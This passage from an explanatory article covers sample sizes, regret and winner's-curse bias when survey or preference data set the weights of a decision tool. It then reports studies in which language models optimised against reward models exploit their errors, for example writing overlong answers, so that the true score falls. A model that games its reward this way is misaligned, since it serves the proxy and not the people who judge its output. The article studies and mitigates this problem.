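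Weights from an indirect survey work the same way. Suppose the hospital's tool counts each life-year gained as one point and each year of waiting as w points. Patient A would gain 10 years and has waited 1, while patient B would gain 6 and has waited 3. A scores 10 + w and B scores 6 + 3w, so the tool treats A if w is below 2 and B if it is above 2. Estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 from two surveys would both lead the tool to treat A, while estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 would lead it to treat different patients, even though they are much closer together.

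### Regret and sample size

Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen. If w is really 2.1 and the developers estimate 1.9, the tool treats A and the regret is 0.2 points. If w is really 4, the same estimate leads to a regret of 4 points. Small errors near a boundary can change a decision with little loss of value, but the losses add up over thousands of patients.

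When the hospital chooses between two rules, its expected regret is the gap in value between them times the chance that it picks the worse one. Suppose it asks 50 people and adopts whichever rule more of them choose, with β set to 1.

| True gap in value | Chance of picking the worse rule | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 8% | 0.03 |
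| 0.6 | 2% | 0.01 |

Expected regret peaks at a middling gap, because mistakes about small gaps are cheap and mistakes about large gaps are rare. With n answers, the peak is about 0.34/√n. To keep expected regret below a tolerance ε whatever the true gap, the developers need

$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.34}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

A tolerance of 0.05 requires about 46 answers, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 1,160. The hospital needed 1,060 answers to detect a gap of 0.2 with 90 per cent power. A survey of 46 answers is enough for choosing a rule, but not for announcing that the public prefers it, because at a gap of 0.2 the hospital would pick the worse rule about one time in four.

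Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, proposed this approach for medical trials. They considered two treatments that either succeed or fail. If doctors adopt whichever treatment succeeds more often in the trial, 145 patients per treatment are enough to keep the expected loss in the success rate to at most one percentage point. If doctors switch to the new treatment only when it is significantly better at the 5 per cent level, the same limit requires 3,488 per treatment. The test makes mistaken switches rare, but doctors then often keep the old treatment when the new one is better. In a case study of a real trial, *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* found that a smaller sample made a significant result less likely but hardly changed the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment.

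The right tolerance depends on how many people the decision affects. In a fairly large survey with n answers, average regret is roughly proportional to 1/n, because quadrupling n halves both the range of gaps that could mislead the hospital and the typical loss within that range. If the rule applies to N patients and each answer costs c, the combined cost of regret and surveying is kN/n + cn for some constant k. This is lowest when n = √(kN/c), so a hospital with 100 times as many patients should ask about 10 times as many people. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* reports the same square-root growth for medical trials. In its example, which included a fixed cost of $1 million, a trial was not worth running for fewer than 3,000 patients.

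These calculations assume that a large enough survey would identify the better option. The assumption fails in the previous section's example of a strong minority, where the hospital would choose A and lose 0.05 in average value no matter how many people each answered once.

### How choosing the best option selects errors

When developers pick the option with the highest estimate, they tend to pick one whose error is positive. Suppose ten options are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate of the winner as the standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws. That maximum is 1.54, so the winner looks 0.46 better than it is. The overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

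| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 |

The regret in every row is zero because all the options are equally good. As *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out, regret depends only on which option the decision-maker selects, not on its estimated value. But the overestimate does harm if the hospital compares the winner with its present rule, whose value it already knows. If all ten new rules are exactly as good as the present one and switching costs 0.3, the hospital will usually estimate a benefit of more than 0.3 and switch, although the true benefit is zero.

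Usually the options differ in true value. If the true values of the ten options have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner's estimate is on average 0.90 above the mean of all the options. Its true value is on average 0.66 above the mean, so the overestimate is 0.24. The best option is on average 0.77 above the mean, so the regret is 0.11. Developers can correct the overestimate by multiplying the winner's lead over the mean by the reliability of the scores, which is 0.74 here. If all the scores are equally precise, this correction shrinks every option's distance from the mean in proportion and doesn't change the choice.

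Collecting more answers reduces these errors only if respondents do not share them. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges.

### Cases unlike those people judged

A system that searches widely also finds unusual cases. Suppose respondents compared patients who had waited up to three years, and the fitted weight for each year is 0.1 too high. Scores are then at most 0.3 points too high for these patients, but a full point too high for someone who has waited ten years. A tool that picks the highest-scoring patients will favour those whose scores it overestimates most. The weighted sum may also be wrong for long waits, since respondents might not think a tenth year matters as much as the first.

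Reward models for language models have the same weakness. If people usually prefer the longer of two short answers, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A language model trained on its scores will then write answers far longer than any that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimised system's outputs a "generalization gap".

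If true values and random errors are independent and normally distributed, options with higher estimates still have higher true values on average, but the differences are smaller than the estimates suggest. More optimisation then gives diminishing returns but does not make the outcome worse. However, when the reward model fails on unfamiliar cases, more optimisation can lower the true value.

### Experiments on optimising against a reward model

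Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true value. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, then optimised a language model's answers against these smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

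As optimisation increased, the true score first rose and then fell. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, the gain followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and optimised outputs, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it with values up to 60,000.

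More comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage from over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once. The gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as better. Because people contradict themselves, these figures probably understate how many human comparisons developers would need.

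Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, analysed how fast a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry model converges on the true preference probabilities. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks like

$$n^{-s/(s+m)}$$

where m is the number of features that describe each answer and s is larger when the true reward function is smoother. If s is 2 and m is 8, the bound shrinks like n<sup>−0.2</sup>, and halving it takes 32 times as many comparisons. With hundreds of features and the same s, the bound would hardly shrink at all. Real reward models may learn faster than this if only a few features matter.

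Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model need not get the distances between scores right, because any model that ranks answers correctly will pick the same best answer. This is true when a system chooses from a list, but not when it has to weigh risks. The hospital needs to know how far apart the results are in value to choose between a policy with a certain, moderate result and one with an even chance of a very good or very bad result.

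Their experiments used 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, again labelled by a reward model, with 5 to 38 per cent of the labels wrong. The Bradley–Terry model did best when fewer than 10 per cent were wrong. With more errors, its performance fell more than that of a simpler classifier, which predicts whether an answer will win without considering the answer it is compared with. When both answers to a prompt were of middling quality, reward models trained on the comparisons often failed to improve the system's outputs. Comparing answers to different prompts helped then, probably because such pairs differed more.

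Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much M comparisons can improve a system. They assume that true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and optimised systems. If K is smaller than the logarithm, the developers could gain by optimising further. If the logarithm is smaller, they have used all the information in the comparisons, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the estimate.

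Researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, then found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest true score for each. The best gain rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest reward model. It implies that going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The formula fitted slightly less well when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest model almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

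### When wrong labels do little harm

None of these three studies used human answers. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human labels with synthetic ones computed from a known reward function. They trained a simulated figure to stand, walk or run over ten rounds of feedback. In each round, 50 people judged each pair of movements, and the majority answer became the human label.

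The table shows how often the two kinds of label matched in the first round, when the researchers used the same pairs for both. It also shows how well the trained systems performed, where 1 is the performance of a system trained directly on the known reward.

| Task | Matching labels, first round | After one round: human, synthetic | After the last round: human, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.96 |
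| Walk | 75% | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.60 |

Until the last round, human and synthetic labels led to nearly the same performance on all three tasks. The labels matched least often for running, yet the two running systems performed most alike after one round, so similar behaviour did not require close agreement between labels. One likely reason is that many mismatches involved movements of similar quality, where a wrong label has little effect. People also labelled some pairs as ties, while the synthetic labels included no ties in the first round.

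Systems trained on human labels fell behind those trained on synthetic labels once feedback ended and training continued. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people could no longer guide a system that was already close to the target. Reward models trained on people's labels also generalised less well to movements nobody had judged. Part of the gap may reflect a difference between people's goals and the reward function, since the researchers used that function both to produce the synthetic labels and to measure performance.

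Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not improve performance overall. After one round, performance was 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 when pairs were selected at random. Performance for running was slightly higher, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

### What developers can do about errors

Developers can collect more comparisons where the decision is sensitive to the estimate. To find these cases, they can draw many plausible sets of weights from the fitted model, run the tool with each set on a realistic patient list, and count how often its choices change. If the estimate of w is 1.9 with a standard error of 0.2, the choice between patients A and B is uncertain, but a choice that changes only at w = 4 is safe. The hospital could then ask about trade-offs in which a year of waiting is worth about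 two life-years. However, extra answers soon bring little improvement. Under the two-rule formula, going from 46 answers to 1,160 lowers the highest expected regret only from 0.05 to 0.01.

The tool can also act cautiously by subtracting a standard error from each option's estimated advantage over the present rule, then choosing the option with the highest result. It would then choose an option with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.1 over one with 0.6 and 0.3, because the adjusted values are 0.4 and 0.3. This protects against options that look good by luck, but if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option's expected advantage is 0.1 lower. The method also disadvantages new policies simply because few people have judged them.

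Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ, but models trained on the same answers can all give the same wrong score. A simpler precaution is to limit how far optimisation can move the system from its original behaviour, though this also prevents some real improvements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving further away had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early and gave no higher true score at the same distance.

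Developers can also ask people again after deployment, when the system has produced cases that the first survey missed. Gao and colleagues estimated this benefit for reinforcement learning, where the gain follows R = d(a − b log d). Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the true score. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that a and b stay the same in every round. New rounds also would not remove the loss from random error.

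Each round also needs new respondents, and the system's mistakes affect people until the developers correct them. This may be acceptable for a chatbot whose answers are too long. But a patient who misses a scarce treatment because of a wrong weight may not benefit from a better estimate next year, so the hospital has more reason to be cautious from the start.
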